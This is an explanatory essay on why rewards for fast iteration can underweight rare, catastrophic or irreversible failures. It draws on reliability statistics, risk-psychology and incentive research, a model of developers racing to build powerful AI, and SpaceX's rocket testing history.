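# Why a reward for fast iteration may underweight rare catastrophic failures in technology development

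## Iteration, rare failures and irreversible failures: the basic ideas

*Fast iteration* means improving a technology through many short cycles in which engineers build a version, run it until something breaks, work out why and change the design. Much aircraft, rocket and software development has worked this way, and firms and governments often favour whoever completes the cycles fastest. A *reward for fast iteration* is any payment, contract, deadline, promotion or market advantage that grows with the number or speed of visible cycles.

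Rewards for fast iteration may underweight failures that rarely appear in trials. A few of these failures do damage so large or so permanent that the lesson comes too late to use. Incentives and human psychology contribute, but the problem starts with fairly simple arithmetic that applies even to careful engineers under no pressure.

### Why the cycle works

Iteration has an impressive record of improving performance and cutting costs. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour needed per aircraft by the same fraction (Novikov, 2026, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*). A plot of performance against accumulated trials or output is called a *learning curve*, and researchers have since drawn such curves for people, animals, factories and neural networks. In manufacturing, the 200th item typically costs 80%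 as much as the 100th, according to *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009). At that rate, the 400th costs 64% as much as the 100th.

McNerney and colleagues also built a model of how trial and error could produce such a curve. In the model, a technology has many components, each of which affects some others. At every step the model picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and for everything that depends on it, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. Costs drop quickly at first and then more slowly, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress is slower when the components depend more on one another. A bad draw wastes only one step, because the model goes back to the old design. This is a reasonable assumption for a workshop, but not for some technologies.

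Iteration also removes faults, and it tends to remove the frequent ones first. Bishop and Bloomfield worked this out for software in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. If engineers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure, a fault with an average failure rate of λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after time t. After 1,000 hours of use, a fault that causes a failure about once in 10 hours is almost certainly gone. One that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours still has a 37% chance of being there, and one that causes a failure once in 100,000 hours has a 99% chance.

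The surviving faults that contribute most to the failure rate are those with a rate near 1/t. Even these add at most 1/(et) each, where e is about 2.718, so a program that began with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). With 31 faults, the number in one experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield used as a check, the worst case is about one failure in 88 cycles after 1,000 cycles of use, and about one in 880 after 10,000. The derivation assumes steady conditions of use and repairs that do not affect other faults. The guarantee covers only how often the system fails, so a fault that freezes a screen counts the same as one that kills the operator.

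Repetition alone doesn't guarantee improvement either, even where every failure is survivable. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, followed repeated attempts in 776,721 applications for US medical research grants, 58,111 start-up companies and 170,350 terrorist attacks. On average, the last failed attempt before a success was better than the first, though less clearly for start-ups than for grants and attacks. Yet the group that never succeeded was about as large as the group that did, and its members had failed about as many times. In the model that Yin and colleagues fitted to these data, the difference between the groups is how much of their earlier attempts people carry over into the next one, so observing and changing matter at least as much as trying again.

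### Rare, catastrophic and irreversible

Discussions of dangerous technology often conflate three properties of failures: rarity, catastrophic scale and irreversibility. A *rare failure* is so unlikely in each trial that it will usually not occur during the period over which backers judge the programme. A *catastrophic failure* causes a loss far larger than the gain from any single successful trial. After an *irreversible failure*, nobody can restore the earlier state, and in the extreme case nobody can try again.

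A failure can be rare, catastrophic or irreversible without being the other two. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in a ticket machine's memory and freezes it is rare, but a restart fixes the machine. A new rocket that explodes on its launch pad may cost its maker many times what a successful flight would have earned, which makes the failure catastrophic. But such explosions are not especially rare early in a rocket programme, and if nobody was hurt, the company can rebuild the pad and fly again. A typing error in a letter to 10,000 customers is common and nearly harmless, but nobody can call the letters back once they are in the post.

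Irreversibility also depends on point of view. An air crash is final for the passengers, but the airline industry recovers and investigators learn a good deal from the wreckage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for any error that later good performance cannot repair, such as a self-driving car's crash. In the terms used here, such an error is an irreversible failure, and whether it is also catastrophic depends on the size of the loss. The car's passengers and its manufacturer may well disagree about whether the crash is irreversible and whether it is catastrophic.

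A *near miss* is a trial that ended well even though something went wrong that could have caused a catastrophe. *Probabilistic risk assessment* is a method of listing the ways a system can fail, assigning each a probability and adding up the probabilities. An *underappreciated risk* is a hazard that people knew about but judged much less likely or less harmful than it was. The *first critical try* is the first trial in which failure would prevent any further trials.

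### What a run of clean trials can show

Let p be the chance of a certain failure in one trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through n of them without seeing that failure is

(1 − p)^n.

If a programme has a 1-in-100 chance of disaster on each trial, its chance of completing 24 trials without one is 0.99^24, or about 79%. The Space Shuttle completed 24 flights before the loss of Challenger. The programme would have to run 69 trials before a disaster became more likely than not. The table gives the chance of a perfect record for other cases.

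| Risk per trial | 24 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 97% | 74% |

Novikov derives the same expression by considering a learner who masters each kind of situation the first time it comes up. The chance that a situation of probability p is still unfamiliar after t trials is then (1 − p)^t. Rare situations therefore tend to be learned last, even by a learner who needs to see each one only once.

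The same formula can be used to find which risks a clean record excludes. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so n trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 3/n. This is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 300 such operations can exclude a death rate above 1%, but excluding one above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 operations without a death.

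The approximation is good for n above 30. For 24 trials without a failure, it gives 12.5%, and the exact figure is just under 12%. So 24 successes are compatible, at the usual standard of evidence, with a failure rate of one in nine.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that, for self-driving cars, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a judgement of how likely various failure rates were before testing began.

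3/n is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when specialists in drug regulation use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects unseen in trials, those frequencies can be higher than the real ones. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using other knowledge as well, because deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Engineers who understand a machine well, for example, may reasonably put its risk far below 3/n, while engineers who have seen several near misses should put it higher than a record without failures suggests.

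The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, but fast iteration changes the design between trials. If 300 clean runs are spread evenly over ten versions of a design, the current version has only 30 behind it, and on a strict reading the ceiling for that version is 10% instead of 1%. Bishop and Bloomfield are less concerned about this, because a fault introduced by a repair obeys the same bound as the others, measured from the time of the repair, and so makes little difference in the long run. But that requires a long period of use after the change, which a programme that alters its design every few weeks may never have.

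### One programme or many

An irreversible failure also changes how gains should be added up. Suppose each cycle raises a programme's value by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending it permanently. Averaged over many such programmes, with the ended ones counted as zero, value grows by 8.9% per cycle (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089). After 100 cycles the average is about 5,000 times its starting value, but only 37% of the programmes still exist. After 500 cycles only about 1 in 150 does, though the average is still growing. An investor with a small stake in every programme would do well. But if there is only one programme, and people need it to survive every cycle, it is more likely than not to have ended by the 69th.

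The average can mislead even when no single loss is final. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a player who starts with $1 and tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads adds 50% to the player's money and tails takes away 40%. The average over many players rises by 5% a toss and passes $130 after 100 tosses, because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money. A typical player, who gets 50 heads and 50 tails, is left with about half a cent.

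Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, attacks the wider school of economics that Peters and others have built on ideas like this one, mainly because it has produced few testable implications. The arithmetic of the coin holds whether or not that criticism is right. An orthodox economist can justify much the same caution by assuming that the value of money is logarithmic, so that losing half of one's money hurts as much as doubling it helps.

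A single irreversible failure is enough to end a process. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. Their examples are a gambler who has lost everything and a species that has died out. Someone who repeatedly accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, each time on the same reasoning, will eventually be ruined. By the formula above, ruin becomes more likely than survival after about 6,900 rounds.

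Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that no finite gain can justify any chance of it. This is hard to accept as it stands, because it gives no way to choose between two courses of action that both carry some chance of ruin, and doing nothing may well carry such a chance too.

The conclusion that ruin is certain also assumes that the risk does not fall over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the risk per period summed over all future time. Survival is possible as long as X is finite. If the risk starts at 1% per cycle and halves every cycle, X is about 2% and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

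They use this to argue for speed, because a civilisation that halts at a dangerous level of technology keeps running that level's risk every year, whereas faster progress may bring it to a safer level sooner. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. The argument is weaker when the experiments themselves are dangerous. In the simplest such case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, running a series of risky experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, and never running the later ones can lower it.

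It therefore matters a great deal how the risk per cycle falls. The risk from a repairable fault falls because people see the fault and fix it. If a failure ends the programme, nobody is left to make the repair, so the knowledge has to come from somewhere else. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a learner faces two untried actions and has no way to tell them apart. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, so no method of trial and error can guarantee a good result. Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor who already knows which actions to avoid, and to carry lessons over from similar situations.

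For a new technology there may be no such mentor. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two other sources of knowledge. *Learning by doing* means finding out about a technology by scaling it up, and *learning by waiting* means finding out as time passes at a fixed scale. In the paper's model scale can only go up, so learning by doing may lock in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one. A reward for fast iteration rewards only learning by doing. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the most important failures will appear in a form that people can survive and repair before an irreversible one occurs.

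## Why a reward for speed counts rare failures too little

Suppose two teams are developing the same technology, and each year their backer pays a bonus to the one that completes more cycles. Team A runs 20 cycles a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin. Team B spends longer on checks, so it runs only 10 cycles a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 risk. Team A has about a 98% chance of getting through any given year unharmed, and it wins the bonus whenever it does. Over 30 years, however, Team A has only about a 55% chance of surviving all 600 of its cycles (0.999^600), while Team B has a 97% chance of surviving all 300 of its own (0.9999^300).

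The backer can learn almost nothing about this difference from one year's results. If the backer initially thinks a team is equally likely to have A's risk per cycle or B's, 20 clean cycles should raise the probability of the safer level from 50% to about 50.5%. But the backer can easily see that A completed twice as many cycles.

Whether the bonus is a mistake depends on how much damage ruin does. Allowing for the chance of ruin, A completes about 451 cycles on average in 30 years and B about 296. If ruin only meant that the team stopped work, A would be the better choice for a backer with a 30-year horizon, and B wouldn't catch up on average for about 85 years. B is the better choice over 30 years only if ruin does further damage worth more than about 370 successful cycles. The bankruptcy of a small company may well do less damage than that, and an accident that kills thousands of people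 probably does more, but the bonus is the same in both cases.

A sensible backer would estimate the damage and adjust the bonus. Several things get in the way, starting with how people learn the odds.

### Learning the odds from a short record

Reading that a machine fails once in ten runs is different from watching it run a few times. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared these two ways of learning about risk in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a study of 100 students at the Technion in Israel. The students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each press drew an outcome from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

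In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss is slightly better on average, but 72% of the students who learned by pressing buttons gambled, compared with 36% of those who read the odds. Another problem offered a sure gain of 3 or an 80% chance of gaining 4, and 88% of the button-pressers gambled, compared with 36% of the readers. Over all six problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight, although one was not statistically significant.

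Much of this happened because the students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses split between the two buttons. Of the students, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Small samples produce this pattern even when the draws are fair. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event. On average, these people will see the event twice, but more of them will see it too rarely (392 see it once or not at all) than too often (323 see it three times or more). The students' later draws also predicted their choices better than their earlier draws did (75% of choices against 59%), and a rare event is seldom the most recent one.

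A yearly bonus may add to the problem by dividing a long record into short ones. Team A's backer might have ten years of data and still base each bonus on only the last 20 cycles.

Later research supports the effect, but it is smaller than the first experiment suggested and depends on the kind of choice. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap between the groups was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It was much smaller when both options were risky, and on one measure it almost vanished. It also shrank as participants worked through more problems. Paying people according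 to their choices had no detectable effect on it.

If this carries over to engineering, the bias should be worst when engineers compare a slow method, whose drawbacks are certain, with a fast one that carries a small chance of disaster. It should matter less when they choose between two fast methods.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is psychological. Wulff and colleagues found that it persisted even in trials where the frequencies people had seen closely matched the true odds. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they controlled for biases in sampling. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that the two groups also differ in what they can know, because a handful of draws justifies less confidence than a stated probability does. The case against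 rewarding speed depends mainly on the sampling effect, not on how this disagreement is resolved, and the sampling effect is large. Wulff and colleagues found that when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of trials.

A bigger worry is that these results may not apply to engineers. The students began without knowing the buttons' possible outcomes, they played for cents, and the rarest event in the original six problems had a 2.5% chance. The failures discussed here are often far rarer, which makes the sampling problem worse. But engineers know before they launch a rocket that it can explode, and they can consult theory, tests of individual parts and other people's accidents. The bias does harm only if decision-makers give these sources less weight than the programme's own run of successes.

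### Near misses that pass for successes

Near misses are usually more common than the disasters they resemble, so they could provide some of the warnings missing from a short record, but only if people notice them and treat them as bad news.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and gave lower ratings only to the manager whose mission had failed. If superiors at a real company judge the same way, a manager who spends a month preventing near misses gets no credit for that work and finishes the project a month later.

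Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect people's own choices in a simulated mission, where participants decided how much risk to take with a Mars rover. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

Taking more risks after near misses could be reasonable, since a machine that has survived several close calls may be sturdier than its designers feared. Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation didn't fit well, because participants felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A programme could therefore keep a sound estimate in its risk register while the people running it became more willing to take risks.

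Near misses don't always have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risk after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and less if they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. In an article on PreventionWeb, the researchers give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. Its owner could conclude that the hillside is safe or that only the trees saved the house.

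Managers can influence which interpretation people choose. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study co-written by the management researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's significance. A reward for fast iteration shifts the emphasis towards efficiency, so people in a programme that pays for speed may recognise fewer of its near misses. The study did not test bonuses, however.

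Repeated success can also lead people to make a machine less safe. In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) use the loss of that Space Shuttle to describe a process they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both are trying to learn from experience. With each success, they grow more confident and come to think that some safety margin was larger than necessary. They reduce it, which slightly lowers the chance of success, and they continue doing this until there is a serious failure.

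Suppose a team trims a safety margin after every success, and each trim raises the risk of failure in the next trial by 10%. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000, it passes 1 in 1,000 after 25 trims and is close to 1 in 100 after 48. The team has a 91% chance of completing the first 48 trials without a failure, even though the next trial would be almost 100 times as risky as the first.

Some trimming is sensible, because first versions often contain a good deal that turns out to be unnecessary, and removing it is one way iteration cuts costs. But a success with all the margins in place doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, someone has to measure how close each part came to failing, and people have less reason to do so when things are going well. In research on airlines described by Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley note that recent success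 tends to make people complacent and reduce their search for further improvements.

A serious accident usually reverses the drift away from safety, but only for a while. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by the management scholar Francisco Polidoro, which found that such an accident pushes a firm towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation. The effect then fades, the other priorities return, and new errors follow. This cycle is a poor way to learn even when every accident is survivable, and an accident that isn't survivable leaves no chance to learn from it.

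### Paying for the part that can be counted

So far the people involved have been honestly mistaken about the risk. Pay can lead to much the same behaviour when they know better.

In economics, a principal hires an agent to do a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that appear in tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may let quality slip or neglect the machine.

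In the model, the agent divides attention among tasks, and the principal sees only noisy measures of the results. The wage is

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + β,

where each x is a measured result, each α is the pay for one more unit of it, and β is a fixed salary. In the main version of the model, the agent's personal cost depends only on the total attention given to all the tasks. An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, so the agent spends it wherever it earns most. If a task has no usable measure, it has no α, and even a small bonus for a competing task will draw attention away from it.

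Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and each test cycle takes four hours. Each cycle is worth $1,000 to the firm, which pays the engineer a $100 bonus for it. The engineer could instead spend some of the time looking for rare faults, and each hour of looking would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $1bn accident. That hour is worth $1,000 to the firm, four times as much as an hour of testing. But spending 20 hours a week this way would cost the engineer $500 a week in lost bonuses, and nobody could tell from the year's results whether the time had achieved anything.

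Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the firm can measure output well and the agent would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for the one that is easy to measure. The case for a fixed wage assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a salary alone, which seems true of most engineers.

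The paper's other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with a strong bonus, and the tasks that are hard to measure to another, who is paid mostly a salary. In a development programme, one group would earn bonuses for running cycles, and a separate group on fixed pay would look for rare faults. This works only as far as the tasks can be separated. An inspector can look for cracks in a finished tank, but much of the care that prevents rare failures goes into design and construction, and the people doing that work are also under pressure to work fast.

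Paying a team only for safety would instead encourage it to neglect progress. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an agent who bears the gains and losses in a machine's value may use it too cautiously unless the agent also has a strong incentive to produce. Similarly, a team that loses its bonus after any accident and gains nothing from progress can protect itself by never testing anything.

### When most of the loss falls on someone else

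Even a firm that estimates every risk correctly may take steps that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a step gains a firm $10m and carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1tn loss. The expected loss is $100m, ten times the gain. But if the firm can lose at most $10bn, its own expected loss is only $1m, and the step is worth $9m to its owners.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses situations of this kind. People are "judgment proof" if they cannot pay all that a court might order them to. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with assets of $100m that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may spend too little on safety if it does.

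In the model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident with loss L. The best level for everyone together minimises

x + p(x)L.

An injurer who cares only about the average outcome and has assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. The smaller y is, the less care the injurer takes, and below some level of assets the injurer takes none.

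Suppose a safety device would cut the chance of the $1tn loss in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent $90m of expected losses, of which the firm would bear only $900,000. If the device costs $2m, the firm won't buy it, although it is worth 45 times its price.

Shavell shows that the shortfall in care is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than proper care, so taking proper care removes its liability completely. If the device costs $950,000 and courts regard it as proper care, a firm facing $1m in expected liability would buy it under negligence. It would not under strict liability, because it would still have to pay for any accident it caused despite the device. If the device costs $2m, the firm would not buy it under either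 rule. Courts may also not know what proper care is for a new technology.

The firm in the example will accept the step at any risk below 1 in 1,000, but society as a whole should refuse it at any risk above 1 in 100,000. Private and public interests therefore conflict at every risk between those two figures. Testing can't easily show where in this range the true risk lies. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 trials without a failure to exclude a risk above 1 in 100,000.

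A defender of speed can fairly reply that the firm's $10m is also only part of the gain. New products often bring more benefit to customers and to companies that copy them than to the inventor. If these others gain $100m from the step, the total gain is $110m, and the step is worth taking after all. A firm that ignores most of the losses it might cause could still take too little risk, because it also receives only a small part of the benefits.

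This reply works for the decision to proceed, but much less well for the decision about safety. Customers may get nearly the same benefit whether or not the firm buys the $2m device, so their benefit gives the firm no extra reason to buy it. The firm therefore still spends too little on safety, even when the technology as a whole is well worth having. Safety measures that cause long delays are an exception, because the delay hurts customers too.

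### Races between developers

A firm has less control over the reward for finishing before a rival than over its own bonuses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

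A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ. The team behind can overtake by cutting its safety. Doing so is worthwhile until its own chance of a safe victory, s₂, has fallen to (1 − e)s₁, which is what it gets by letting the leader win. To stay in front, the leader must keep s₁ − s₂ no larger than Δ. Putting the two together gives

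s₁ = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if it is 0.2 or less, the leader takes no risk at all.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams can see each other's capability, the average lead is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous. It does so because teams can see when the race is close, and both then cut more corners. A larger μ makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on differences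 in skill and less on cutting corners.

In this model, a cautious team that slows down may let a careless one win. This problem is separate from small samples and limited liability, because everyone judges the risk correctly and everyone suffers the consequences of a failure.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that safety always reduces speed, and that the disaster comes only after the race. In many industries an unsafe product loses customers during the race, so care helps a firm win. An airline whose aircraft kept crashing, for example, would soon lose passengers to its competitors. The model fits best where a failure is too rare to show up during the race.

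### Where the argument can fail

People sometimes do take rare events seriously. When Hertwig and colleagues described a 10% chance of a large loss in words and numbers, most students paid to avoid it. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) treat descriptions, such as warnings, and personal experience as powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk. A society that hears vivid descriptions of an unlikely disaster may therefore restrict a technology too much, while the people who work on it every day may worry too little.

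Relying on experience isn't always worse than relying on stated odds. Hertwig and colleagues open their paper with a vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while doctors know it but have also seen many vaccinated children and hardly ever a seizure. The doctors worry less about the vaccine, and they are right to recommend it. Their experience is a good guide here because the harm from a seizure is limited and because other doctors have recorded enough seizures to measure how often they occur. With a new technology, the harm from a rare failure may not be limited, and developers may have too few recorded cases to estimate how often it happens.

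Reputation and liability restrain firms when they could cover the possible loss. If an accident would cost the firm in the earlier example $5bn in damages and lost sales, its owners would bear the full loss. Damage beyond $10bn doesn't affect them, and that limit already includes the value of the firm's reputation. Reputation also restrains firms only as far as customers can judge risk, and customers usually have the same short record to go on as everyone else.

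Managers may have even less at stake than the owners. A manager who runs Team A for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving with five bonuses and no disaster.

The best objection is that more trials reveal rare faults sooner. Suppose both teams' machines have a survivable fault that shows up once in 1,000 cycles and is easy to repair once seen. On average, Team A will find it after 50 years, Team B after 100, and a third team running 200 cycles a year after five. If engineers fix the fault the first time it appears, each team suffers exactly one failure from it, however fast it works. Faster teams get the repaired machine sooner, so a reward for fast iteration is a good idea in this case.

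In the example of the two teams, almost all of A's disadvantage comes from its higher risk per cycle rather than its speed. A team that ran cycles as fast as A, but with B's risk of 1 in 10,000 per cycle, would have a 94% chance of surviving 30 years, only three percentage points below B's. The bonus therefore does much more harm if teams can earn it by skipping checks than if they earn it through better tools or cheaper parts.

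This argument applies only if the failure is rare enough that it is unlikely to appear while people are earning their rewards, and harmful enough to outweigh the benefits of the extra cycles. Going faster must also take time or attention away from preventing the failure, or else each extra trial must be dangerous in itself. Finally, the people who decide must either lack a reliable warning from another source, such as near misses or analysis, or have too little to lose to act on one. A company that trims the safety margins on a passenger vehicle after every successful trip could meet all of these conditions, while a software company that tests a new photo editor on its own computers meets few of them.

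## SpaceX: test failures that could be afforded

An uncrewed test rocket can be almost as well suited to fast iteration as a photo editor, though it looks far more dangerous. The best evidence comes from SpaceX, the American company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. SpaceX has blown up many rockets, but it has also launched more than 80% of all the mass that reached orbit each year since 2023, according to its stock-market prospectus, which Fortune (2026) describes.

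### From Falcon 1 to Falcon 9

SpaceX's first rocket, the two-stage Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights. On the first, in March 2006, a corroded nut let fuel leak and the engine caught fire within a minute. A year later, the second rocket got much higher before propellant sloshing in a tank sent the upper stage out of control. The third, in August 2008, had a new first-stage engine that kept producing slight thrust for longer after shutdown, which pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. Engineers lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and eight weeks later the fourth rocket reached orbit with a dummy payload.

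The third flight ended sooner than the second because an improvement had introduced a fault. It also destroyed satellites belonging to the US military and NASA, although NASA's was only the size of a loaf of bread and had taken six months to build. Customers who launch satellites on a new, cheap rocket know roughly what they are risking.

SpaceX came close to an irreversible failure. Musk has said that the company had no money for a fifth attempt. If each early launch has a 30% chance of success, about one in four companies with money for four launches will fail all four times (0.7^4 = 24%), and few people will study their methods afterwards.

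Falcon 9, a much larger rocket with nine engines of the same family in its first stage, did better from the start. None of its first 18 flights was a total failure. The 19th broke up in June 2015, and in September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the pad during fuelling for a ground test, destroying a customer's satellite. The next failed launch came in July 2024, when an oxygen leak in the upper stage left a batch of satellites too low to survive. Not counting the pad explosion, SpaceX had launched Falcon 9 and its three-core version, Falcon Heavy, 720 times by 29 November 2026, with 717 full successes, two failures in flight and one partial failure.

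The current version, Block 5, has failed once in 650 launches. This is an excellent record for a rocket, but at the same rate an airport with 650 departures a day would have about one failed flight a day. The record also can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 137.

SpaceX spent even less on learning to land its boosters. A booster is the first stage, which lifts the rocket off the ground, and it accounts for about 60% of the price of a launch if nobody recovers it. Other companies let their boosters fall into the sea. SpaceX practised landing boosters after they had done their job on a customer's launch, so a crash destroyed something the company would have lost anyway. This made the conditions very good for trial and error. The first landing succeeded in December 2015, and by late November 2026 SpaceX had landed 679 boosters in 692 attempts.

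### Flying unfinished vehicles

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to build a rocket with two reusable stages. It is 124 metres tall and consists of a 33-engine booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX develops it by flying vehicles it knows are unfinished. The first 13 test flights all stayed short of orbit (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). On such a path, the ship comes down over a chosen stretch of ocean even if its engines never restart, whereas a disabled ship in orbit could come down almost anywhere along its track.

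When nobody is aboard a test, the main thing SpaceX can lose is the vehicle, and it often expects to. Edwards reports in *SpaceX catches Starship for first time in Texas, making space history* that after the company lost a booster in November 2026, Musk wrote that the early vehicles were already outdated and that the loss would not change the timetable. If a company would have scrapped a prototype anyway, it mostly loses in an explosion what engineers could have learned from taking the vehicle apart.

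Cameras and sensors transmit data throughout each test, so even after an explosion engineers can often see which engine stopped and at what second. Test failures have led to hundreds of design changes, according to Roulette and Wang (2026).

SpaceX also builds the next vehicle before it flies the current one, which shortens the wait after a failure, but the next vehicle may already contain the fault. Hans Koenigsmann, formerly the company's vice president of flight reliability, told Roulette and Wang that building up production so early also means each change to the rocket requires a change to the factory.

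Roulette and Wang report that SpaceX has spent more than $15bn on Starship, compared with about $400m to develop Falcon 9. In 2025 it spent $3bn on the programme and flew five tests, an average of $600m per flight, although much of that money presumably went into factories and launch pads that it will keep using. A company with as little money as SpaceX had before Falcon 1's fourth flight could not have afforded to test this way.

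The reward for speed is large. The Space Review explains that Falcon 9 can't carry the next generation of satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, while one Starship should carry 60 of them. The company's growth plans therefore depend on how soon and how often Starship can fly. But when a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket and delivers no satellites. Since its owners hope to fly thousands of times a year, they have good reason to find even fairly rare faults that would destroy a rocket, but less reason to worry about harm to other people.

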